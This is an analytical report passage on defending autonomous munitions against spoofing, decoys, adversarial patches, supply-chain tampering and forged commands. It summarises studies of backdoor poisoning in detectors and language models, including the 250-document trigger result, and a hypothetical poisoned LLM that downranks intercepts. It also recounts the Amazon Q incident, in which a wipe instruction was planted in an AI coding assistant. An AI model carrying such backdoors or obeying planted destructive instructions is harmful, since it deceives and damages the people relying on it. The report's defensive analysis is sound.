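Terrain matching can check a satellite position against the ground below. An altimeter measures the rise and fall of the terrain, and software finds the matching stretch of a stored map. Image matching does the same with a camera and stored pictures. If satellite fixes have a standard deviation of 15 metres and terrain fixes 30 metres, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(15² + 30²), or about 34 metres. An alarm set at five standard deviations triggers when the two positions differ by about 170 metres. If a spoofer shifts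 the satellite position by one metre per second, that takes roughly three minutes. The munition is then 170 metres off course, which may be tolerable in a desert but not on the edge of a town.

The Belfer Center's paper, by Catherine Mignone, traces terrain matching to 1983 and image matching to the Tomahawk cruise missile of 1986. Image matching fails in cloud, in unusual light or when the season changes, and terrain matching fails over flat ground. Magnetic navigation, which compares local variations in the Earth's magnetic field with a map, still lacks a good public map of the whole world. Mignone therefore wants the Pentagon to require layered navigation, in which the next method takes over when one fails.

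Mignone illustrates this with a browser simulation of a 25-kilometre flight under full cloud across Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea. Image matching produced no fixes, terrain matching produced 31, magnetic navigation produced ten, and the drone had to rely on inertial sensors alone three times. This is weak evidence. She says that the simulation validates no hardware, and it leaves out spoofing. Pratas is also a low coral atoll surrounded by open sea, where terrain matching should do badly.

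### Decoys and disguises

A munition with perfect navigation can still strike a decoy. If the enemy sets out three convincing decoys for each real radar, a munition that cannot tell them apart has a 25% chance of hitting a real one. A decoy close to civilians is worse, because striking it is an unintended engagement as well as a wasted munition.

The defence is to require a second feature that is hard to imitate, such as the heat of a generator. Suppose that each of two independent tests accepts 90% of real radars and 20% of decoys. If an object must pass both, only 4% of decoys get through, but so do only 81% of real radars, and missed targets nearly double, from 10% to 19%. If the enemy puts a heater in every decoy, more than 4% of decoys will pass.

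A disguise makes a dangerous object look harmless. Houthi forces have attacked ships in the Red Sea with explosive boats converted from fishing craft, some with dummies aboard. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied how a port could recognise such boats. He first tried adversarial patches on images of hulls. They hid the boat from the camera's software in up to 29% of attempts, but none of the 420 configurations made the software label a hostile boat as harmless. A hidden boat still shows up on radar, and a radar track without a matching camera detection can trigger an alarm. A boat disguised as a fishing vessel passes that check because the camera detects it.

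Reifschneider therefore compares the camera's label with the boat's movement. For boats that pass as pleasure craft and head straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles, a limit on how fast they close the distance caught 94–95%, compared with 12% for a limit on speed alone. An attacker who stays below the closing limit needs at least 31 minutes to cover the last six nautical miles, but one who turns towards the port late may leave the defenders only about a minute.

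The two limits together also flagged 12.3% of harmless pleasure boats. If the port's guns fired on every flagged boat, they would kill far more holidaymakers than attackers, so people can only use the check to decide where to look. The tests were run entirely on a computer, using recorded transponder tracks in place of radar.

### Patterns that fool a trained model

An attacker finds an adversarial pattern by solving an optimisation problem with constraints:

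*choose the pattern p that minimises the average of s(v(x, p)) over many views v, with p in P*

Here *x* is the vehicle, and *v*(*x*, *p*) is a picture of it with pattern *p* applied, taken from some distance and angle and in some light. The score *s* is the detector's confidence that the picture contains a vehicle. The attacker averages over many views because he cannot choose where the drone will look from. *P* is the set of patterns he can use. For a digital attack, it might contain all changes too small for a person to notice. For a physical attack, it contains only patterns that fit on the roof, can be reproduced by a printer, and are coarse enough for a distant camera to pick up.

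An attack's success rate on digital images is therefore often a poor guide to how well it will work in the field. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested adversarial patterns in digital images and on real cars. They had full knowledge of the detector they attacked, an old model called YOLOv3. In digital images, strips around the car worked best and cut the detector's confidence by 86%. They then printed the patterns and filmed real cars from a building about 40 metres high and from a drone at about 60 metres. The table gives the remaining confidence as a share of the confidence without a pattern. Where two figures appear, they come from separate tests.

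| Pattern | Height | Conditions | Confidence left |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 40 m | Moving, sun and shade | 29% and 34% |
| On the roof | 40 m | Parked, sun | 25% and 29% |
| On the roof | 40 m | Parked, shade | 20% and 26% |
| Around the car | 40 m | Parked, sun | 43% and 75% |
| On the roof | 60 m | Parked, sun | 51% and 75% |
| On the roof | 60 m | Parked, shade | 21% |

The paper's abstract gives only the roof pattern's range at 40 metres, 20–34%, which makes the pattern look more dependable than it was. These figures also measure the detector's confidence, not how often it missed the car. Rain, snow and fog were tested only digitally. In those tests, simulated weather lowered the detector's accuracy score from 56% to 34% even without a pattern, so bad weather alone may cause a drone to miss cars.

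Another field test detected no effect from printed adversarial decals. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured which colours their printer could produce and built that limit into the optimisation. Surprisingly, this made the attack stronger against three of six models that label each pixel of an image. The success rate in simulation was 12.1%. The field test could not rule out a rate as high as 13.3%, so the decals may fail outdoors or may work as well as they did in simulation.

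*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports the highest recent success rates, but the target was a 1:18 scale model. Camouflage on the model succeeded in 66% to 73% of attempts, depending on the type of detector, which was lower than in simulation.

How well an adversarial pattern fools a detector depends on the camera's angle and distance. In the mostly simulated tests of *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), patterns worked better when viewed from higher up, because the detector could no longer use the wheels as a clue. This is a problem for drones, which usually look down. Greater distance helps the defender. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that a detector's accuracy against printed patches recovered from 60% to 85%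 as the camera moved back to nine metres.

These tests show that a printed pattern can weaken a known detector at ranges of tens of metres. None of them used a military detector or showed that a pattern would work from a kilometre away against a model the attacker has never examined. Capturing a munition would let the attacker examine the model, but distance would remain an obstacle.

### What each defence costs

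Military satellite signals are very hard to forge because their codes are secret, but an enemy can still jam them, and jamming did most of the reported damage in Ukraine. If a jammed receiver falls back on civilian signals, an enemy can jam the military signal and spoof the civilian one, as some experts suspect Iran did to an American drone in 2011. Designers should therefore forbid a silent fallback. Without one, a jammed weapon has no satellite position and will miss more targets unless it has another way to navigate. Using military signals also requires loading secret keys into every munition and protecting those keys.

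Directional antennas help against both jamming and spoofing. An array of small antennas can reduce its sensitivity towards a jammer while still receiving satellites elsewhere in the sky. It can suppress at most one fewer jammer than it has antennas, so four jammers can defeat a four-antenna array. Two antennas can also reveal a simple spoofer, because real signals arrive from all over the sky while the spoofer's all come from one place. Bhatti and Humphreys recommend this for ships, where bulk and cost matter less than on a small drone. On a munition that costs a few thousand dollars, the extra antennas may not be worth the price.

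Extra sensors add weight and cost, and they protect against deception only if no single trick can fool them all. Fog degrades both cameras and laser scanners, so they make a poor pair. A camera and a radar are better, although Reifschneider's pleasure boats show that even a good pair can produce many false alarms.

Adversarial training shows the model attacked images with the correct labels. In terms of the optimisation problem, the designer looks for the model that does best against the worst pattern the attacker can find. The method prepares a model mainly for the kinds of pattern in its training, and an attacker who obtains the new model can run the optimisation again. It also tends to make the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, which means more missed targets every day in return for fewer on the day of an attack. (Corrupted training data is a separate problem.)

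Software can also try to find a patch and remove it from the image. Two such defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses* worked against printed patches. A third tended to mistake people for patches. In a weapon, that error could remove a civilian from the image just before a strike.

The last defence is to refuse to attack when disagreement between sensors creates too much doubt about the target. The acceptable level of doubt depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that near a town, hitting the wrong target is 20 times as bad as hitting the intended radar is good. Attacking then makes sense only if the probability that the target is genuine exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. Over open sea, where a mistake might be only twice as bad as a correct hit is good, the threshold falls to about 67%. If a conflict between sensors lowers the probability from 97% to 90%, the munition should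 hold off near a town but may attack at sea.

Software that recognises objects must pass on how uncertain each label is. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, find that robots and similar systems rarely do this. The part that plans movement receives only the label, and then acts when it should take a second look.

Refusing to attack when a check fails has the same weakness as abandoning an attack when the radio link fails, because a cheap jammer or a crude spoofer may trigger the refusal on every flight. A force that loses many munitions this way will be tempted to switch the check off, and a more careful spoofer can then redirect later ones.

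An enemy has less reason to force a munition to abort if designers give the munition alternatives, such as navigating by terrain, looking again from another angle or leaving the jammed area. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that can either return home or fly on through the jamming until it regains a satellite signal. A jammer also has to transmit, which reveals its location. Ukrainian forces have exploited this by sending drones to destroy known Russian jammers before firing HIMARS rockets.

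## Protecting training data, models, software and parts

Spoofing or a painted truck can deceive a munition only while it is in flight. An enemy who gains access to the munition's supply chain can introduce an error months before launch, and the error will be in every munition that runs the same software.

The radar-hunting munition's camera depends on a model trained on labelled pictures to recognise radar trucks. Many people handle that model before the munition flies.

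| Step | Who could alter it | What they might do | Record that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting pictures | Anyone who uploads to a public collection | Add doctored pictures | Source and fingerprint of each picture |
| Labelling | A contractor's staff | Label civilian trucks as radars | Name of each labeller, and a second opinion on a sample |
| Choosing a ready-made model | Its publisher, or someone posing as the publisher | Hide malware or a trigger in the file | Publisher's signature |
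| Training | An engineer, or a malicious software package | Swap the data or change the result | Log of the exact data, code and settings |
| Shrinking the model to fit on board | An engineer, or the maker of the conversion tool | Activate a flaw that lay dormant in the larger version | Results of both versions on the same pictures |
| Integration | The company that assembles the software | Replace a component | Signed build record and parts list |
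| Field update | A technician, or a thief with the signing key | Install a false version | The munition's own log of versions |

A fingerprint is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one pixel changes the number, so the fingerprint shows whether anyone has altered a picture since its owner recorded the fingerprint. It cannot detect earlier deception. If an enemy parks a marked truck where a reconnaissance drone will film it, the picture is genuine and matches its fingerprint.

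Developers often start from a ready-made model because training one from scratch takes far more pictures and computing time. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a paper from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, reports that more than 100 malicious models turned up in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They exploited a file format that can run an attacker's code as soon as somebody loads the model. Others using the same weakness were still appearing a year later.

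Developers usually shrink a model by storing its numbers less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. Smith and Ingram cite research in which this rounding itself triggered hidden behaviour, both in language models and in models that detect objects. Developers therefore have to test the version they will deploy, because it may behave badly even if the larger version passed its tests.

### Poisoning and backdoors

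Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Some poisoning makes the model less accurate overall. If a clean model labels 94% of 10,000 test pictures correctly and a poisoned one labels only 80% correctly, testers see 1,400 extra errors and investigate, unless the attacker has altered the test pictures too.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a sticker with a particular pattern. If no test picture contains the sticker, the model can still score 94%. Testers are unlikely to find the trigger by guessing, because even a 10 by 10 grid of black or white squares has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns. Near matches may also set off the backdoor, which makes the search easier but still impractical.

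Checking the labels in training data reveals tampering only if the attacker changed the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker subtly alters the images and leaves every label correct.

### The AutoDetect study

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested data poisoning on pictures of military vehicles. For their dataset, MilCivVeh, they collected 1,456 pictures from public sources and labelled 2,438 objects in them as civilian cars, military trucks or tanks.

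They then modified an existing attack, BadDet. They blended a colourful square patch into some of the training pictures and relabelled the objects in them as military trucks. If the attack works, an enemy can put the patch beside a civilian car and the detector will report a military truck. The researchers retrained two common detectors on the poisoned pictures, with patches from 10 to 50 pixels wide. The table gives the most successful patch size in each case. The ordinary score is F1, which counts both false and missed identifications and would be 100 for a perfect detector.

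| Detector | Training pictures poisoned | Patched test pictures misread as trucks | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |

The attack was much less stealthy than a backdoor should be. Once it worked about half the time, the ordinary score had already fallen by more than 20 points. The detectors also mistook many pictures without a patch for trucks, often at a similar or higher rate. They seem to have learned the false labels more than the trigger, so the experiment mostly produced poisoning that ordinary tests catch. Liezenga and colleagues consider such attacks on object detectors underdeveloped, but warn that stealthier clean-label attacks already work on simpler image classifiers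 with less poisoned data and might transfer to detectors.

The second half of the study covers AutoDetect, which looks for poisoned pictures before training. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers trained the autoencoder on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds artificial patches badly. AutoDetect averages the error over every 25-by-25-pixel square and flags the picture if the highest average is unusually high compared with clean pictures.

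The detection method scored 0.941 on the military pictures, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen patched picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 94.1% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.965 and 0.970 on two collections of everyday photographs. PAD, an existing method that the researchers adapted, scored 0.902 on the military pictures but only 0.633 and 0.725 on the everyday photographs.

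Half of the pictures in these tests were poisoned, far more than a developer should expect. Suppose 100 pictures out of 100,000 are poisoned and the software misclassifies 5% of both the clean and the poisoned pictures. It would flag 95 poisoned pictures and 4,995 clean ones. Someone would then have to check 5,090 pictures, which is tedious but much less work than checking all 100,000.

AutoDetect was almost useless against small patches. For patches 10 pixels wide, its score on everyday photographs was 0.503, and shrinking the squares to match raised it only to 0.632. The researchers doubt that such small patches can poison a model, but their most successful attack on YOLOv10 at 30% poisoning used a 10-pixel patch. The false labels, rather than the patch, may explain that result, so it is still unclear whether patches this small can poison a model.

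The study has other limits. Most of the military pictures show vehicles from the ground, but a drone would see them from above. The researchers added every patch digitally and never photographed a printed one. AutoDetect also needs a small set of pictures known to be clean, 99 here. The researchers did not check whether a model is safe when trained on the pictures left after the flagged ones are removed.

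### Two hundred and fifty documents

Language models are exposed in a different way because they learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to make a language model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team, which included the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, the trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack worked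 at every model size tested with 250 documents but not with 100, and the models wrote normal text when the trigger was absent. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

In smaller experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in these experiments. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers continued training the model on clean text.

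Later work partly supports these findings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning about 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made a backdoor work more than 90% of the time. Later clean training on pairs of better and worse answers deactivated it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), by contrast, a backdoor survived later clean training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and their benchmark scores matched a clean model's. Because that attack poisoned 0.1% of the data, it provides little evidence about whether a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough.

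The attacker's skill seems to explain some of the disagreement. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), one simple backdoor kept up to 91% of its effect after further training in a model with half a billion parameters, but only 4% in a model three times the size. A backdoor optimised to last kept nearly all of its effect.

None of these later experiments appears to test 250 documents on a model larger than 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that gibberish is a simple goal, so success with it does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data. The finding is good evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model, but much weaker evidence that anyone can plant a specific falsehood in one with little effort.

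Poisoning is a risk to the fusion platform if a language model summarises intercepts or ranks reports there. An enemy could use a unit's code name as the trigger and try to make the model rate any message containing it as unimportant. If this worked, analysts would see little activity in that unit's sector. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrates a similar effect in a poisoned language model that misclassifies security alerts.

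The figure of 250 does not apply to the model behind a munition's camera, which is far smaller and is trained on labelled pictures, possibly with none from the open web. The 20% to 40% that the TNO attack needed is not reassuring either. MilCivVeh is so small that 20% of it is fewer than 300 pictures, and the study cannot show whether the share or the number of pictures matters. Answering that would require repeating the attack on image collections of very different sizes.

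### What signatures and parts lists prove

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from and who has handled it since. If investigators find that a labelling company employed an enemy agent, they can use the record to identify which pictures to remove and which models to retrain. Without it, they may have to discard the whole collection.

A digital signature protects the finished model. The developer uses a secret key to turn the file's fingerprint into a signature, and the munition holds a matching public key that can check signatures but not make them. An enemy who takes apart a captured munition therefore finds nothing that lets him sign a false update. He could still steal the secret key from the developer, so the developer should keep it off ordinary networks and could require signatures from two organisations.

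A digital signature proves who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. If someone poisoned a model before it was signed, the poisoned model will still pass the signature check.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and the components those depend on. When somebody finds a flaw in one, the owner can look up which weapons contain it. The list needs to give each component's source and fingerprint as well as its name. In late 2022, as Smith and Ingram describe, attackers uploaded a malicious package to a public index under the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a common AI toolkit. Installation software fetched the attackers' version, which stole usernames and files. A list of names would still have looked correct, but the source and fingerprint could have exposed the switch.

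Many software bills of materials (SBOMs) will have gaps for some time. CyberScoop describes private companies' adoption of SBOMs as sluggish, and the Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary* says that the Pentagon's software procurement has "little to no supply chain visibility".

An AI bill of materials extends the idea of a bill of materials to models and their training data. Code.mil's *Play* on AI workflows, a US military guide for software teams, says that a draft Pentagon instruction introduced the term. The final text of what seems to be the same instruction doesn't use the term.

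Checks on foreign components ask who owns, funds or controls a supplier. These checks are useful, but nationality is only a rough guide to risk. A domestic company may send its images abroad for labelling, and an open-source project may accept code from unknown contributors in any country. A software list also does not cover chips. A hidden circuit in a processor could bypass the signature check, so the most critical chips need to come from a trusted factory or have samples physically inspected.

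### The Pentagon's September instruction

Many of these requirements appear in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. The instruction has been in force since 8 September. Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed it on 31 August.

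Its best-known rule is that developers must treat AI-written code as "unverified input" and give it the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions, and the development team stays accountable for the result. Developers may put non-public code into an AI tool only if the tool runs on the department's systems and the department has approved it. Tools for writing the department's own software must also meet the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025).

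For software in general, the instruction requires a software bill of materials (SBOM) and a verifiable record of how each program was produced. Before choosing an outside component, officials must consider whether its releases are signed and whether an adversary might own or influence the project. For open-source software, they must also consider who can approve changes, because a project run by an established foundation differs from one run by a few unaudited individuals.

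These rules are sensible, but they suit ordinary code better than trained models, which nobody can review line by line. The instruction requires AI teams to set performance benchmarks and meet them before deployment, but a model with a well-made backdoor will still meet them. Teams must also keep a record of the models and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". Read literally, that covers an AI coding assistant but perhaps not the images used to train a munition to recognise radars. The required adversarial testing covers build systems, code and running applications, again with no mention of training data. The department should state explicitly that the record must include a weapon's training data.

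The instruction also exempts research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use, by which time it may be too late to establish who labelled the training images.

Speed is a main aim of the document. It directs officials to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level, reuse software across the department by default and accept one another's security evidence instead of repeating the checks. Reuse saves time and lets many programmes benefit from one careful review, but it also puts any flaw in the shared software into many weapons. The minimum integrity protection for the shared facilities that build this software is only moderate, although the instruction separately requires build systems to have protection that matches the mission. A facility that builds software for the radar hunter should therefore be well above the minimum.

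### Fast updates against safe ones

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy requires tests to confirm that a weapon's AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before forces receive a weapon that needs senior review, its makers must also show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. But the directive also requires tests after each change to check that critical safety features still work, and further tests if the change creates a new operating state.

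Suppose a force fires 50 radar-hunting munitions a day, and a new enemy decoy wastes 30 of them. A retrained model would solve the problem, but testing it for two weeks before release would mean wasting another 14 × 30 = 420 munitions. Skipping the tests would expose all 1,000 munitions in stock to a bad update. If there is a 1% chance that the update makes every one of them attack the wrong target, the expected number of wrong attacks is ten. The two choices are then equally bad if one wrong attack matters as much as 42 wasted munitions. A wrong attack surely matters more than that near a town, but may not over open sea. The calculation also overstates the benefit of testing, because it assumes that two weeks of tests would catch the bad update.

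Designers can make this choice easier. They can keep the search box, the time limit and the abort function in separate memory that a model update cannot rewrite, which leaves testers less to recheck. They can also automate the tests in advance, so that a new model runs against thousands of stored scenes overnight.

Updates also carry different risks, so one that only removes objects from the munition's list of permitted targets could be approved faster than one that adds them. It would still need a signature, because an enemy could otherwise forge an update that removes every radar from the list.

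The panel could avoid the added delay of a new senior review by approving a range of updates at the start, such as retraining on new decoys within the same class of target.

### One forged update and a thousand munitions

One compromised software update can reach many users. In July 2025, according to War on the Rocks, an attacker exploited a flaw in the build process for Amazon Q Developer, a commercial AI coding assistant, and inserted an instruction to wipe users' systems and delete their cloud resources. The malicious version went out as an official release and stayed available for two days. The product had more than 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error by the attacker prevented damage.

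The attacker did not have to forge anything users could check. If the weapon in the earlier example had received its software through a build process like this one, every munition would probably have accepted the update as genuine.

In a staged release, a few munitions receive the update first. Suppose the owner updates ten of the 1,000 radar hunters and flies them on a test range. If all goes well, one unit receives another 90 and fires 30 of them. The remaining 900 get the update only after that. The table shows how often the owner would catch three kinds of malicious update, assuming that each flight is equally likely to reveal the fault.

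| Malicious update | Chance that one flight reveals it | Caught on the test range | Caught before the last 900 receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| Subtle | 2% | 18% | 55% |
| Waits for a trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Staging works very well against careless attackers and honest mistakes, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor that waits for a date or a radio signal unless someone finds the backdoor by other means.

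Staged release is also harder with munitions than with phones or reusable drones, which run the new software every day and can report problems. Problems don't show up while a single-use munition is in its crate, so the owner has to use up some in test flights. Neither the directive nor the September instruction appears to require staged release.

The owner needs to be able to undo a bad update. The instruction requires mechanisms for rollback, which means returning to an earlier version, and Code.mil's *Play* on AI tool chains recommends the same for models. Rollback can also help an attacker, who may reinstall an old version with a known flaw. Smith and Ingram describe a similar trick with Keras, another AI toolkit. A newer release blocked a dangerous feature, but loading a model file from an older release brought the vulnerable code back. A munition should therefore accept an earlier version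 only with a freshly signed order, and never a version that its owner has withdrawn.

A cautious force could also leave 200 of its 1,000 munitions on the previous version for a few months. Those 200 would still be vulnerable to the new decoy, but the forged update could not affect them.

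## Who can command, stop or alter a weapon

Whoever can install an update on a munition decides how it behaves on later flights. Authority over a weapon also includes the power to start, redirect and stop it. Armed forces usually divide these powers among several people, and an enemy may gain one without the others.

| Power over the radar-hunting munition | Who should hold it | Who else might gain it |
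|---|---|---|
| Start | The commander who approves the mission and the crew that launches | Someone who forges a launch order |
| Redirect | The operator, by radio | A thief with the radio key, or a spoofer who shifts the munition's position |
| Stop | The operator, by radio | A jammer, if the munition disarms when it loses contact |
| Modify | The owner's software office | A supplier, or a thief with the signing key |

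### How a munition checks an order

Twelve minutes into a flight, the operator of munition 417 learns that a field hospital has opened in the eastern part of the search box. She orders the munition to search only the western 6 kilometres. Her computer writes down the recipient, the command, the new target area, a time window (14:12 to 14:15) and a counter. The counter is 8, because the munition's last order was number 7. The computer then calculates a cryptographic tag, a number that depends on a secret key and every part of the message:

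*tag = f(key, recipient, command, target area, time window, counter)*

The munition repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the two tags. If they match, it checks that it is the recipient, that the order's number, 8, is higher than the last one it recorded, 7, and that its clock reads between 14:12 and 14:15. It changes the box and records 8 as the last order only if all these checks pass.

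| What the enemy does | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| Invents an order without the key | Tag |
| Moves the corners of the box in a genuine order | Tag |
| Sends munition 417's order to munition 418 | Recipient |
| Records an order and sends it again | Counter |
| Jams an order, records it and delivers it 20 minutes late | Time window |
| Jams every order | Nothing |
| Sends an order with a stolen key | Nothing |
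| Sends an order from a computer inside headquarters | Nothing |

If a munition that had not yet received order 8 checked only the counter and not the time window, it would accept the order 20 minutes late, even if the operator had since changed her mind.

The authentication tag on an order must be long enough that an enemy is very unlikely to guess it. An enemy who sends 1,000 guesses a second for 40 minutes makes 2.4 million guesses. With a 64-bit tag, his chance of success is about 1 in 8 trillion. With a 32-bit tag, it is about 1 in 1,800 against a single munition, but if he attacks 1,000 munitions this way, there is a 43% chance that at least one accepts a false order.

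The munition also needs a clock that outsiders cannot set. If it takes the time from satellites, a spoofer can turn the clock back so that the munition accepts an expired order. The munition can instead set its clock before launch and then ignore satellite time, because a cheap quartz clock that gains or loses 20 millionths of a second per second drifts by only a twentieth of a second during the flight.

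Encryption, which hides the content of a message, is a separate protection. In 2009, American officials acknowledged that militants in Iraq had used software costing about $26 to watch unencrypted video from American drones. The militants had no apparent way of controlling the drones. If a navy encrypted its orders but did not include a counter to detect repeats, an enemy could replay an order without being able to read it.

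A valid authentication tag on an order proves only that the sender could use the key. It does not prove that a commander made a lawful decision, or that the person at the keyboard was the operator. An intruder in the headquarters network who can make the computer tag his own orders does not need to copy the key. Requiring a second tag from another headquarters helps, provided that the two headquarters do not share a network, a password system or a maintenance contractor.

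Designers can also limit what a valid order can do. A crew might load an outer boundary by cable before launch, and the munition would then accept radio orders to shrink its search area but reject any that would extend it past the boundary. Someone who stole the radio key could still stop the munition but could not send it to a town outside the boundary.

### When the link goes silent

Lost-link behaviour is what an uncrewed system is set to do when it loses contact with its operator. The basic options are to continue, return or disarm, and an enemy who jams the link can trigger whichever one the designer chose.

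If the weapon continues, its operators lose the chance to stop a mistake. If it disarms, the radar survives and the enemy may collect an intact munition from a field. Returning suits a reusable drone, but it means abandoning the mission and may bring an armed aircraft back over friendly troops. An enemy who knows the return route can also wait along it.

The figures in the next table are invented, on the assumption that 100 munitions acting alone would hit 60 radars and four wrong targets, and that an operator with a working link would stop three of those four mistakes. The last two columns add one point for each radar hit and, as in the earlier example, subtract 20 points for each wrong target hit near a town and two for each one hit at sea.

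| Situation | Radars hit | Wrong targets | Score near a town | Score at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link works | 60 | 1 | 40 | 58 |
| Jammed, munitions continue | 60 | 4 | −20 | 52 |
| Jammed, munitions disarm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The owner should set the weapon to disarm by default near the town and to continue by default at sea. The owner then loses 40 points to jamming near the town but only six at sea. No default prevents jamming from doing harm where the operator's judgment matters a great deal.

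A single munition can carry both defaults and switch between them when it crosses a set line on the map, provided nobody has spoofed its position. It can also climb or change course for a few minutes to find the signal again before disarming, so that a brief interruption doesn't end the mission and an enemy jamming the signal has to keep transmitting.

The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets for themselves after losing communications, but fully autonomous weapons could still do so.

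Lost-link behaviour can also fail without enemy interference. In September 2009, operators lost control of an American Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and an American fighter shot it down because it was about to leave the country. In August 2010, a Navy helicopter drone lost its link over Maryland. A software fault prevented it from returning to base, and it entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control from another ground station.

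### Limits fixed before launch

Limits on area, time and the number of engagements still apply when the link is dead. Each depends on something different inside the munition.

| Limit | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | An accurate position | A spoofer shifts the ground that the munition actually searches |
| Time | An accurate clock | The clock follows false satellite time |
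| Number of engagements | A count of attacks, or the weapons on board | Members of a group cannot hear one another and lose count |

A shorter time limit also makes the area limit more reliable, because people have less time to move into the area. A refugee convoy at 30 km/h covers 20 kilometres in 40 minutes. To be sure that no such convoy can reach the box in that time, a commander has to check everything within 20 kilometres of it before launch, about 2,200 square kilometres including the box. With a ten-minute limit, the distance falls to 5 kilometres and the area to about 380 square kilometres. But the munition then flies only 20 kilometres instead of 80, so it searches at most a quarter as much ground.

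The number of engagements is the easiest limit to enforce on a munition that destroys itself in its only attack. On a reusable drone with four missiles, software has to count the shots unless the crew loads fewer missiles. A limit for a whole group is harder to enforce. If 50 drones may make ten attacks between them, each has to receive reports of the others' attacks, and jamming can block those reports and leave every drone with a count of zero. It is safer to authorize ten drones before launch to make one attack each and use the other 40 only for searching.

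All three limits reflect what the commander knew at launch. If a ceasefire begins five minutes into the flight, a munition with no link can keep searching for another 35 minutes. Operating without a link protects the munition from jamming, but it also means nobody can recall it. An artillery shell cannot be recalled either, but it is in flight for only a minute or so.

### The stop command

A recall can often get through jamming that blocks video, because it is short enough to send slowly. Under ideal conditions, a jammer 5 kilometres away reaches the munition with 400 times the power of an equally strong friendly transmitter 100 kilometres away. If the friendly transmitter slows from 10,000 bits a second to 25, it puts 400 times as much energy into each bit, which cancels the jammer's advantage. Video is impossible at that speed, but a 200-bit recall takes eight seconds. The munition can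 receive it without transmitting, so listening does not reveal its position.

The Pentagon's AI principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. An intruder who learns how to send a valid stop order to every munition can use that ability to disarm the whole force, and its owner may at first mistake the attack for enemy jamming.

The scores in the lost-link table roughly show when the risk is worth taking. Near the town, the munitions do more harm than good without an operator, so the commander should not launch them without a stop command. At sea, the stop command raises the score from 52 to 58, so it is worth having only if the chance of an intruder using it to stop the whole force is below about 10%. The calculation leaves out shared flaws, which make the stop command more valuable because one order could end a mass failure.

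Nuclear forces have generally decided against having a command that stops a missile after launch. American test missiles carry receivers that let a safety officer destroy them in flight, but operational nuclear missiles do not. A common objection to adding them is that an enemy with the codes could destroy the missiles in flight. Without them, however, nobody can call back a missile launched by mistake.

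Designers can make a stolen stop command less useful to an intruder. The command can make munitions circle for ten minutes instead of disarming them permanently, which gives headquarters time to notice the theft and cancel the command. Designers can also restrict the command to munitions in flight, so that an intruder cannot disable the hundreds still in their crates. A ship's close-in gun does not need a radio command, because a sailor beside it can use a switch wired to the firing circuit.

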